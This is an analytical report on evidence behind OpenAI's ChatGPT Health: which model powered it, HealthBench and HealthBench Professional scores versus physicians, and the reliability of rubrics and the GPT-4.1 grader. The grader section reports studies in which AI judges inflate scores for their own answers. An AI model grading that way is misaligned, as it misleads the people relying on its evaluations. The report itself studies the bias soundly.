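A difference of one percentage point in the error rate would hardly change a headline score, but it could affect tens of thousands of people a week. OpenAI reported 230 million weekly users. If one in a hundred of them had an urgent problem, that would be 2.3 million people. With GPT-5 thinking's high-stakes error rate of 0.4%, about 9,000 of them would get a reply that didn't inform them properly. With the mini model's 1.4% it would be about 32,000, and with GPT-4o's 20.6% about 470,000. These numbers only indicate the scale, because the one in a hundred is a guess and the error rates come from selected conversations. The 230 million also covers all of ChatGPT, whereas ChatGPT Health began with a small group.

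### Which model did ChatGPT Health use?

OpenAI's January announcement doesn't name the model behind ChatGPT Health. It says the company built its work with physicians "directly into" that model, which could be a general ChatGPT model or a version with extra training for health.

The only direct evidence of which model ran ChatGPT Health points to one smaller than GPT-5.2, which was the obvious guess. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), which *Nature Medicine* published in February, describes its test conditions in a supplementary table. The researchers, from Mount Sinai in New York, used the product's web interface from January 9 to 11, starting two days after the announcement. Their entry for the model includes the words "gpt-5-mini thinking backbone per study log" and also mentions what the interface displayed, so they may have copied the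 name from the screen. Nothing in the table suggests that OpenAI supplied it.

OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed or denied this. DHInsights reports that a spokesperson objected to the study's use of single prompts because OpenAI had designed the product for conversations with follow-up questions. Gizmodo reports that a spokesperson described ChatGPT as a work in progress. Neither reported response addresses the model.

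Even if the log is accurate, it may not describe what most users got. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said that a router automatically chose between a fast model and a thinking model for each request, and that "a mini version of each model" took over once a user reached the usage limit. The Mount Sinai supplement lists 1,248 prompts and says five people collected the data, an average of about 250 prompts each. If similar limits applied to ChatGPT Health in January, the researchers might have reached them and used a mini model for much of the test, while a patient with three questions about a blood test would probably have stayed within them.

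Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave GPT-5.2 the prompts that ChatGPT Health had received for all 16 versions of one of the Mount Sinai asthma cases. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, while ChatGPT Health had done so only once. The product may not have been running GPT-5.2, but its instructions or a lower reasoning setting could also explain the mismatch, because GPT-5.2's behavior evidently depends on small differences in the prompt. On a similar asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, it chose the emergency option in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter.

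The log is therefore the best evidence available. It indicates that a mini model likely answered at least some of the researchers' prompts, but it doesn't establish which model answered other users' prompts.

OpenAI had published a HealthBench score for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which is almost certainly the model in the log. It scored 64.1 on the full benchmark, slightly above GPT-5.2 Thinking's 63.3 and far above the 47.6 of GPT-5.2 Instant, then the default for free users. OpenAI's chart also shows it ahead of the much larger o3 on all three versions of the benchmark. So even if ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model, the HealthBench scores give no reason to think its users were worse off.

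The same model had an error rate of 1.4% on OpenAI's high-stakes conversations, while the Mount Sinai researchers found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged one small group of emergencies in about half of its responses. The two tests use different cases and measure different things, so the percentages can't be compared directly. But a reader who had known the model's name in January and looked up its scores would have had little warning of the Mount Sinai result.

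### How far a model's score carries over to the product

The same model can score differently depending on how long it spends reasoning. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in use, to reflect "the vast majority of usage", and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. A HealthBench score from the highest setting would overstate the performance of a product that mostly uses the lowest. The 16-point gap between GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking gives some idea of how much reasoning can matter, although the two may differ in other ways.

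The product's own instructions probably matter less than the choice of model. OpenAI noted, when discussing an earlier attempt to make ChatGPT less flattering, that such instructions have "a more limited impact" on answers than further training does. This is a fair reason to expect a model's general behavior to carry over to ChatGPT Health. If its answers on HealthBench usually include questions about symptoms the user left out, its answers in the product probably will too.

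Users could also change how ChatGPT Health behaved by adding their own instructions, including requests to avoid sensitive topics or frame replies differently. Someone afraid of cancer might ask it never to mention the disease, and then ask about a lump. The product could also search the web, read photos and files, and draw on a user's other chats. HealthBench grades one written reply to a fixed conversation, so its scores don't cover any of these features.

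Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave acceptable triage advice 81.8% of the time on average, using the basic versions of the 60 Mount Sinai cases and the original prompts. ChatGPT Health's figure in the Mount Sinai data was 80.0%, close to the models' average, even though its answers to the asthma case were very different from GPT-5.2's. Average performance seems to carry over from model to product better than particular strengths or failures do. The comparison is rough, because it covers triage rather than HealthBench and because the two OpenAI models in it were newer than any that ChatGPT Health could have used in January.

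Scores also go out of date as models change. OpenAI gave free users of ChatGPT a new model, GPT-5.3 Instant, in March 2026 and another, GPT-5.5 Instant, in May. Because OpenAI had never said which model ran ChatGPT Health, early users could not tell from its public announcements whether or when the model behind their health answers had changed. The changes can be large. In June, OpenAI reported that the share of health responses in which its monitoring flagged a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. This figure comes from real use, so it is more relevant to the product than a benchmark score. But OpenAI did not publish the rate itself, and a 71% fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.3%.

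Every plausible candidate for the model behind ChatGPT Health had a published score between 94 and 97 on HealthBench Consensus, so a reader in January could have concluded that the model was probably good at the basics. The candidates' scores varied more on the full benchmark, from 48 to 64, and on HealthBench Hard, from 17 to 42. The scores were not enough to tell how often the finished product would miss an emergency.

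In July, OpenAI named the free and paid models, which let readers look up the right results. It also showed that two people with identical records could get answers of different quality to the same question. The Decoder's *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay* points out that the free model scores lower on health benchmarks and suggests that a subscription "could literally save your life". The free model does score lower, but HealthBench doesn't measure what happens to patients, so its scores can't show whether free users come to more harm.

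## How do the models compare with physicians in OpenAI's own studies?

A HealthBench score of 60 is easier to interpret if physicians have taken the same test. OpenAI has published several comparisons of its models with physicians, and the best models beat the physicians in all of them. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, the only comparison that used HealthBench was eight months old and covered older models. The comparisons that followed are better designed, and one tested a model that free users of the product later received.

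### The 2025 comparison

For the launch of HealthBench, OpenAI asked physicians to respond to conversations from the benchmark. They either wrote an answer without AI or edited a model's answer. OpenAI used two separate sets of model answers, one from September 2024 and one from April 2025. It scored the results against the rubrics.

The Decoder reports that physicians' edits improved the 2024 models' answers, while answers physicians wrote alone scored lowest. The unedited answers from the newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, beat the physicians' answers and matched or exceeded them on all five graded qualities. According to DHInsights, physicians' answers beat those of the 2024 models but were no longer significantly better in 2025. The two accounts agree if DHInsights means the model answers that physicians edited.

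HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's summary that models "outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark". The claim is narrow, and it is accurate on these results.

The editing test is more informative than the test in which physicians wrote alone. Writing alone requires physicians to produce an unfamiliar kind of text from scratch, while editing only requires them to find what is wrong or missing in a finished answer. If physicians could still find errors or omissions in the 2025 answers, their edits should have raised the scores.

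There are two likely reasons why they didn't. Physicians may have overlooked the remaining mistakes when they read the answers, or their changes may not have earned points under the rubrics. In the invented chest-pain case, a physician who deleted the sentence about the antacid would gain 8 points, but would lose 6 of them by also cutting the advice about the front door and the list of medications as clutter.

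### Is the comparison fair to the physicians?

One objection is that physicians don't practice by writing long replies to strangers, and that they lose points on a rubric for what they leave out. Suppose a physician had answered the man with chest pain in one line: "Call an ambulance now, and don't drive yourself." Under the longer rubric, that answer would earn 15 of 40 points, or 0.38, though many colleagues would consider it good advice and it contains nothing dangerous.

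OpenAI accepts part of this objection. The Decoder reports that the company called it an important limitation of the 2025 study, since doctors don't typically write chat-style responses to medical questions.

The models hadn't seen the rubrics for these conversations either, but they may have been better prepared than the physicians. OpenAI has used its physicians' feedback in training, which gives a model practice at the kind of answer the rubrics reward, while a physician who joins the study for an afternoon has had no such practice.

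OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adjusts HealthBench scores for length, subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for shorter answers. In a hypothetical case where a model's answer had 3,000 characters and a physician's had 1,000, this would reduce the model's lead by about 12 points. OpenAI derived the rate by running its own models at different levels of wordiness, so it may not apply to physicians' answers. But the 2025 study did not adjust for length, and an effect of this size could account for a good part of the models' lead.

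The design of OpenAI's later studies is its best reply to the complaint about the checklist, and it addresses most of that complaint. OpenAI gave physicians unlimited time and access to the web, had them work within their own specialties, adjusted scores for length and, in June 2026, asked other physicians to judge the answers. But the studies still test written replies rather than consultations, in which a physician can examine the patient, ask further questions and arrange a follow-up visit.

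Comparing ChatGPT's text with a physician's is a reasonable way to judge the text, but it can't show whether someone would do better with ChatGPT than with an appointment. Without ChatGPT, many users would have searched the web or waited instead of making an appointment.

### What else OpenAI could cite in January

When OpenAI announced its hospital products, the day after ChatGPT Health, it cited two further comparisons with human professionals. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 surpassed the human baseline in every medical role on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from people's paid work. This result is broader than the 2025 one and covers a newer model. But the tasks come from the work of professionals, who know what to ask for and can check the answers.

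The other study was with Penda Health, a healthcare provider in Kenya. The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an interview with Karan Singhal of OpenAI's health team, refers to a randomized trial with Penda in which patients did significantly better if their doctors used AI. A randomized trial that follows patients is much stronger evidence than a comparison of written answers, but this one tested AI used by doctors.

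In January, the evidence that ChatGPT Health could match a physician's written advice came mainly from results for GPT-4.1 and o3, and there is no sign that either model ran the product. Two of the models more likely to have run it, GPT-5 thinking mini and GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored higher than o3 on HealthBench, so they would probably have beaten the 2025 physicians too. That inference is much less safe for GPT-5.2 Instant, which scored clearly lower than o3.

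### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI published a second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of ChatGPT for verified medical professionals in the United States. The benchmark covers consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. TechTarget reports that each task is a conversation a physician wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians, and that physicians also wrote the rubrics. Several rounds of physician review followed.

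OpenAI deliberately made the benchmark difficult. According to The Decoder, about a third of the examples come from red teaming, in which doctors looked for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. This probably helps the physicians in the comparison. Cases included because a model failed on them may not be hard for a specialist, and nobody searched for cases that specialists get wrong.

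The physicians scored 43.7. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool* reports that they answered tasks in their own specialty, with no time limit and with web access.

OpenAI's system cards confirm the newer scores. The GPT-5.5 card reports 51.8 for that model, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra, a figure OpenAI revised on September 22 after finding a mistake in how it had configured the test. The scores of the faster models in ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

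The physicians' score comes from OpenAI's April chart, not from these cards. The Decoder reproduces the chart along with the scores of other companies' models.

| Who wrote the answers | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July version) | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version for ChatGPT) | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 |
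| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August version for ChatGPT) | 44.1 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| **Physicians** | **43.7** |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 38.4 |
| xAI's Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.9 |

OpenAI adjusts the models' scores for length, at 1.47 points per 500 characters. The physicians' score is probably adjusted too, because the April chart's figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to the adjusted figures in the later system cards. If so, brevity alone does not explain the physicians' lower score, since the adjustment would have added 4.4 points for a physician who wrote 500 characters.

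As with the original HealthBench, a score of 43.7 is not a percentage of correct answers. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work, and Singhal said publicly that 99.6% of the responses were rated safe and accurate. That means about 28 failed, if each conversation counted once. In a separate test of 355 examples, three doctors each specified the correct sources, and the product cited those sources more often than other doctors did. Both results are encouraging for clinicians who use the product, but only the second compares it with physicians.

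The table also shows that a product can score much higher than its underlying model. GPT-5.4 gained 11 points when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, about twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Decoder cautions that some of this gain may be due to how OpenAI built the benchmark, and the tasks did come from that product. Still, OpenAI had shown that it could test a finished health product and its model side by side. Its July announcement of Health in ChatGPT doesn't include such a comparison.

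### The free models scored lower than the physicians

OpenAI's claim that its models outperform physicians on this benchmark holds for the larger ones. GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users had when Health in ChatGPT opened in July, scored 5.3 points below the physicians. Two weeks after the opening, OpenAI replaced it with two newer models. The smaller one, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 44.1, about the same as the physicians.

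GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model when ChatGPT Health was announced in January, scored about two points above the physicians on this benchmark, and GPT-5.2 Instant scored eight points below them. The benchmark didn't exist at the time of the announcement. It also uses clinicians' tasks, so the scores don't establish how either model would have done with a patient's questions. But they cast doubt on the claim that "OpenAI's models outperform physicians" applied to every model a user might have used.

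In June, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 Instant performs similarly to its latest frontier models on "an aggregate of health evaluations, including HealthBench Professional". That is hard to reconcile with the system cards, in which GPT-5.5 Instant trails GPT-5.5 by 13 points on HealthBench Professional and by about 5 on the original HealthBench. The aggregate may give weight to other tests that OpenAI hasn't published. A later version might also have scored higher, since the August document mentions a "June Update", but OpenAI's June post dates the tested model to May. The individual scores are a better guide to how the models compare until OpenAI explains the aggregate.

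### Why OpenAI now prefers the newer benchmark

OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress. It believes the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, meaning that random variation in the test increasingly hides real differences between them. It also says that gains on HealthBench Professional have been much better at predicting gains on other tests it runs internally.

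The published scores fit this explanation. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the length-adjusted score rose by 18.5 points on HealthBench Professional and by less than one point on HealthBench. But the scores would also fit if the models had improved a lot at clinicians' work and very little at answering the public. OpenAI's internal tests might rule this out, but outsiders can't see them.

The change leaves a gap in the evidence for the consumer product. OpenAI cited HealthBench for ChatGPT Health in January, but now considers the benchmark nearly saturated for its best models. The July announcement instead reported that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional. This is true of the July versions, but HealthBench Professional tests tasks for clinicians, while the announcement was addressed to patients.

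### The June 2026 panel

OpenAI reported the study closest to ordinary use of ChatGPT Health in its June 18 post. It asked physicians to write responses to "representative health conversations", with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these with responses from older and newer models, 3,500 responses in total. The panel assessed each response's accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for a health decision.

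The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models on these criteria. It also found fewer failures in the model's responses. OpenAI's examples of failures are missing a warning sign or a referral to care, not asking for necessary context, and ignoring local healthcare conditions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* describes a chart in which the model's best result was 89.9%, for instruction following.

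This design addresses several objections to the 2025 study. Physicians judged the responses directly, so the result doesn't depend on an AI grader. The conversations were meant to be representative, whereas HealthBench's were selected for difficulty. GPT-5.5 Instant was also the model that free users of Health in ChatGPT received a month later. If the result is sound, a typical health question to the free product probably got a better answer than a physician would have written.

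The June result also seems to contradict HealthBench Professional, where physicians beat the same model, but both results can be right. HealthBench Professional asks specialists difficult questions from their own field, and a fast general model is most likely to beat them on everyday questions, where clear explanation matters more than rare knowledge. The June result is more relevant to most users of ChatGPT Health, though HealthBench Professional may be more relevant to a user with an unusual disease and a complicated record.

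OpenAI left out much of what a reader would need to judge the study. The post doesn't give the number of physicians or conversations, explain how the 3,500 responses were divided, or state whether the physicians wrote within their own specialties. It also doesn't state whether the panel knew which responses came from a model. Hiding the source of each response might not have been enough, because physicians can often recognize a chatbot's headings and bullet points. Knowing the source could bias them in either direction, depending on what they think of AI.

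The study's size limits what it can show about rare, dangerous mistakes. The chart compares at least three sources of answers: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 Instant and physicians. If OpenAI had divided the responses equally among three sources, each would have contributed about 1,170. Even if the panel had found no life-threatening mistake in 1,170 responses from the model, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 390. (When something never happens in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*.) OpenAI says only that failures were fewer and doesn't give the rates, so a reader can't tell whether the model missed a warning sign in 1% of responses or 10%.

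### Errors flagged in live traffic

The same June post contains the only figure in OpenAI's case that comes from real conversations: the share of health responses that automated monitors flagged for possible factual errors fell 71% over two months. OpenAI didn't publish the share flagged at the start, which someone deciding whether to rely on the product would want to know. It matters a great deal at billions of health messages a week. For every billion responses, a fall from 10% to 2.9% would leave 29 million flagged, while a fall from 0.1% to 0.029% would leave 290,000.

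A drop in flags also doesn't have to mean an equal drop in errors, because the monitor will miss some false statements and flag some true ones. OpenAI doesn't report how often it does either. Suppose the monitor flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 responses in April and 290 in June, and 200 of the flagged responses contained a real error in each month. Flags would have fallen by 71%, but the number of flagged responses with real errors would have stayed the same. The Decoder treated flags as errors when it reported that the rate of incorrect health statements had dropped by 71%.

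That extreme case is unlikely. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant during those two months, and its system card reports significantly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. The new model does not seem to have avoided errors by writing less, since its HealthBench answers were about 200 characters longer on average. Some real improvement is therefore very likely, but its size is uncertain.

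A monitor for factual problems would also miss some of the most serious failures. If a man with chest pain asks about heartburn and receives a correct explanation of heartburn, the monitor would find no false statement. The 71% figure shows that ChatGPT improved on its own earlier answers, but OpenAI has no matching figure for physicians, so it doesn't show how either version compares with a doctor.

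### Tests with connected records

None of these comparisons is described as using a patient's connected records, which are the main feature of ChatGPT Health. When OpenAI announced the wider release in July, it wrote that physicians had "extensively tested Health in ChatGPT before release", and that this helped it to measure and improve performance and safety "with connected health data". Fierce Healthcare reports that the company also tried the product with people from the waitlist and used their feedback to refine it.

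This is the right kind of test because a model can misuse records in ways that HealthBench's conversations can't reveal. It might rely on a prescription the patient stopped taking last year, compare two lab results that used different units, or give a normal heart scan from 2023 more weight than the chest pain the user has today. Physicians working with realistic records could find such mistakes before the public does.

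OpenAI does not appear to have published the results. The July announcement doesn't give the number of physicians or test conversations, the kinds of records used, or how often the product made a serious mistake. The health sections of the August and September system cards report HealthBench scores and simulated conversations about mental health, but nothing on connected records. For ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had released the number of test conversations and the share of responses that doctors considered safe and accurate. The same two figures for Health in ChatGPT would be more useful to its users than a one-point gain on HealthBench.

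## How reliable are the rubrics and the automated grader?

Every HealthBench score depends on criteria that physicians wrote and on GPT-4.1's judgment of whether an answer meets them. GPT-4.1 judges this about as well as a typical physician. The criteria are less reliable, because an answer can contain a dangerous error that none of them covers.

### How OpenAI checked the grader

OpenAI asked physicians to mark whether models' replies met a given criterion, then compared GPT-4.1's marks with theirs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's paper, that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates between 55% and 75%. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709.

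F1 measures how accurately a grader gives one verdict, such as "met". It combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of the criteria actually met that it identifies. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and a perfect grader would score 1. The average is necessary because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A program that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but would miss every unmet criterion, and its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

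Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme, when their grades were compared with those of other physicians. *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench* reports that GPT-4.1, the automated grader, ranked in the top half of the physicians on every theme. Replacing it with one randomly chosen physician would therefore probably not make the scores more accurate.

The check covered only the 34 criteria of HealthBench Consensus, while the full benchmark has more than 48,000. GPT-4.1 may grade the rest more accurately, because many of them name a particular fact, and it is easier to decide whether a reply mentions a drug than whether it expresses the right amount of doubt. But OpenAI's published marks don't show whether it does.

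In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on more specific criteria. They worked with eight physicians to adapt 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, then compared nine grading setups, none using GPT-4.1, with 997 marks the physicians had settled after discussion. The setups' F1 scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.85, against 0.76 for two physicians compared with each other. This comparison somewhat favors the AI graders, because an individual physician's marks are noisier than a settled answer. On 52 English conversations from OpenAI's own check, AI graders scored about 0.67 and the physicians 0.73.

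All nine setups were also stricter than the physicians, scoring conversations 0.05 to 0.22 lower on average than the settled marks implied. Random grading errors mostly cancel out over thousands of conversations, but consistent strictness does not. Two models can therefore be compared only if the same grader marked both, and even then the absolute level of their scores depends partly on the grader.

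### Why physicians disagree

The physicians' judgments from OpenAI's check are public, and Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed all 60,896 of them. The judgments came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases. Each case is one reply to one conversation, judged on one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Chance could explain much of the agreement in the other 77.5%, since two people who each marked 77% of cases as "met" at random would agree about 65% of the time. Still, some other medical judgments are no more consistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed with the reference diagnosis 75% of the time, and only 48% of the time for borderline samples.

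Physicians disagreed most often about whether a reply met a criterion in the themes of context seeking (30.0% of cases) and emergency referrals (25.8%), the two closest to safety. The differences between themes are modest, however, since the lowest rate was 19.2%.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the source of the variation in the marks:

- **The physician (2.4%):** some physicians are more lenient than others in general.
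- **The criterion (15.8%):** replies meet some criteria more often than others.
- **Everything else (81.8%):** this part depends on the particular reply, on how a particular physician read it against a particular criterion, and on chance.

The last figure, 81.8%, includes ordinary differences in quality, because some replies meet a criterion and others don't, so it does not mean that 82% of the marks are unreliable. The first figure is more useful. It is so small that OpenAI could not have solved the problem by dismissing a few physicians who mark unusually. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven such physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting the criteria would not have helped much either, because differences between criteria explain only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement.

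Physicians did disagree more often when information was missing. In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Physicians disagreed about the reply in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out details or written ambiguously. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was unsettled medical evidence, practically the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty.

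A plausible explanation is that when nobody knows whether a treatment works, physicians can agree that a good reply should say so. But if a user writes only that his chest hurts, one physician may picture a 20-year-old with a strained muscle and another a 60-year-old smoker, and they will judge the same reply differently. Adding the missing details to the conversations would therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, since these labels explain only about 3% of it.

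Exactly two raters marked 94% of cases, so most disagreements are one against one, with no majority to indicate who was right. No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't rule out that some of the disagreement is inconsistency rather than a real difference of opinion. In another pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

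GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, but even an ideal grader would fall well short of 1, because when two physicians disagree, it can match only one of them. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting a grader's results separately for cases where physicians agree and cases where they don't. A mistake on a case that every physician found obvious is much more worrying than agreeing with one of two physicians who disagree.

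### Errors that the grader shares with the model

Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai raised a different objection when HealthBench came out. According to OrthoAtlanta, he warned that using AI to grade AI "may hide errors shared by both model and grader". For example, if the tested model and GPT-4.1, the grader, had both learned from outdated web pages that an antibiotic is safe in pregnancy, the model could recommend it and the grader could miss the error.

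How likely this is depends on the criterion. If the physician wrote "warns against this antibiotic in pregnancy", the grader can check the text for that warning. If the criterion only requires accurate information, the grader must rely on what it learned about medicine in training. HealthBench contains criteria of the second kind. In the 79 conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted in 2026, eight rubrics had a criterion awarding points if the response "has no factually incorrect information".

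No study has directly measured how many errors GPT-4.1 shares with the models it grades, but several have tested a related problem, whether models favor their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade one another on HealthBench. They compared each model's scores with the majority verdict of a panel of five models and adjusted for each grader's overall strictness. GPT-5 raised its own scores by 4.6 points out of 100, and one small Google model raised its own by almost 11. The bias was stronger where mistakes matter most, on criteria with negative points and on emergency referrals.

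OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to grade newer models, which avoids having a model grade its own answers. However, GPT-4.1 did grade its own answers in OpenAI's 2025 comparison with physicians. A grader might also favor other models from the same company, but Pombal and colleagues found no sign of this between the two OpenAI models they tested, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b. Each scored the other slightly lower than the panel did. Their study did not test GPT-4.1.

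Other medical tests give mixed results:

- Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models rank one another's answers to 620 questions from US physicians. Every model favored itself, placing its own answer 1.2 positions higher on average than the other models placed it.
- *MedProbeBench* (2026), a test of writing medical guidelines, did use GPT-4.1 as a grader. It scored GPT-5.2 at 0.736, while graders from Anthropic and Google gave the same model 0.741 and 0.739.

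The first result probably overstates the grader's favoritism on HealthBench. Pombal and colleagues found on another benchmark that models favor their own answers much more when comparing answers side by side than when checking one criterion at a time, as HealthBench requires. Favoritism is therefore unlikely to explain large gaps between OpenAI's models and others, but it could change the order of models with similar scores.

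None of these studies settles Nadkarni's objection, because they compare AI graders with other AI graders. If every model on the panel wrongly rates the antibiotic as safe, the panel will miss the error too. Only a check by physicians or against reliable medical sources can catch it.

### Dangerous mistakes that no criterion covers

Even a perfect grader would miss an error that the rubric doesn't mention. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took o3's answers to 500 HealthBench conversations and had another model insert one medical error into each answer, leaving the rest unchanged. They then graded both versions with the original rubric.

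Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, examined 117 of these pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

The most common result was a tie between the two versions. Someone who used HealthBench scores to pick the original answer from each pair, and tossed a coin for ties, would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Farrow and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which an answer with a dose 100 times too high scores the same as the safe one.

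Incorrect doses and thresholds, such as the wrong blood pressure target, were among the errors that the rubrics missed most often, even though the reviewers agreed that these errors could change a patient's treatment. Many rubrics cover the error of telling someone with an emergency to wait, because physicians often anticipate it, but it is much harder for them to anticipate every wrong number.

A better grader would not solve this. Farrow and colleagues repeated part of the test with two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and ties were still the most common result. HealthBench Professional, the newer benchmark that OpenAI now prefers, did even worse, close to guessing. In their sample, its conversations had about two criteria each, compared with 11 in HealthBench, so it was less likely that any criterion would cover the error.

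These errors were planted, so the study doesn't show how often o3 makes such mistakes. A high score could be justified for a model that almost never gets a dose wrong, but if that model started making dosing errors, its developer would see little sign of them in its HealthBench score.

Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results. In 380 pairs where the rubric scores had been tied, this caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes by o3, but with so many answers flagged, a physician still has to sort out the results.

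### Expert opinion instead of guidelines

HealthBench does not require physicians to cite a guideline or clinical trial for the rubric criteria they write. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, call this way of writing rubrics subjective and hard to extend. They propose a rival benchmark in which an AI agent searches clinical guidelines and related evidence and derives the criteria from what it finds.

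Basing criteria on guidelines makes each one easier to verify and to update when the evidence changes, but it narrows the test. The version Chen and colleagues published has 92 questions, all about one type of lung cancer. Guidelines also don't help much in judging whether a frightened patient will understand a reply.

Physicians' opinions usually agree with guidelines, at least in the one OpenAI benchmark with figures on this. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compares the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional with published guidelines. Of the 985 criteria with medical content, 881 (89%) matched a passage in a guideline and only 28 contradicted one. An AI system did most of the matching, and the paper gives 86% as a cautious estimate. Agreement might be lower for the original HealthBench, since it has many more criteria and covers more countries,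 but this result makes it unlikely that most of its criteria are idiosyncratic.

Some criteria are simply mistakes. While adapting the 79 conversations, the physicians working with Hisada and colleagues found these in HealthBench's original rubrics:

- One user asks whether to call an air ambulance for a sweating patient with chest pain and falling blood pressure. The rubric subtracts 8 points for explaining what to do when emergency services arrive.
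- A new mother who takes an antidepressant asks how to feel less groggy. One criterion awards 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip doses, and another subtracts 10 for recommending this without consulting her psychiatrist.
- One criterion breaks off in the middle of a sentence: "Uses heavily technical terms like."
- Several rubrics reward a piece of advice and also penalize its absence, so the same behavior counts twice.

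The first two are alarming because a model could lose points for giving safe advice, but they seem to be rare. In the final review, physicians flagged 67 items out of more than 1,000 and traced about a third of those, or roughly 2% of the criteria, to the original benchmark. The true share is probably higher, since specialists had already repaired some criteria earlier. Errors at this rate would hardly affect an average over 5,000 conversations, but are a good reason to read the rubric before drawing conclusions from any single low score.

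### Using the rubrics in another country

Two Japanese studies tested how well HealthBench works in a different health system. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) machine-translated all 5,000 conversations into Japanese and had an AI model judge which ones fitted Japanese medicine. About 17% of the conversations and 61% of the rubrics needed changes. The counts suggest that each label covers a whole rubric, so a single foreign detail could be enough to include a rubric in the 61%, which makes the problem look larger than it is. No physician checked the labels.

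In one example, someone newly diagnosed with diabetes asked what to eat. GPT-4.1 recommended tofu and natto, which are common sources of protein in Japan. The grader marked a criterion as not met, partly because the reply didn't mention tempeh, cottage cheese or Greek yogurt.

In a 2026 study, Hisada and colleagues had physicians adapt the rubrics to Japan, then graded 18 models with both the adapted version and a plain translation. The models' average score was only 0.027 higher with the adapted version, and about 91% of model pairs were ranked in the same order. But when the same replies were graded with both versions, the verdict changed for 17.7% of the criteria that the physicians had reworded. Regrading unchanged criteria altered 7.3% of verdicts, so most of the difference came from the wording.

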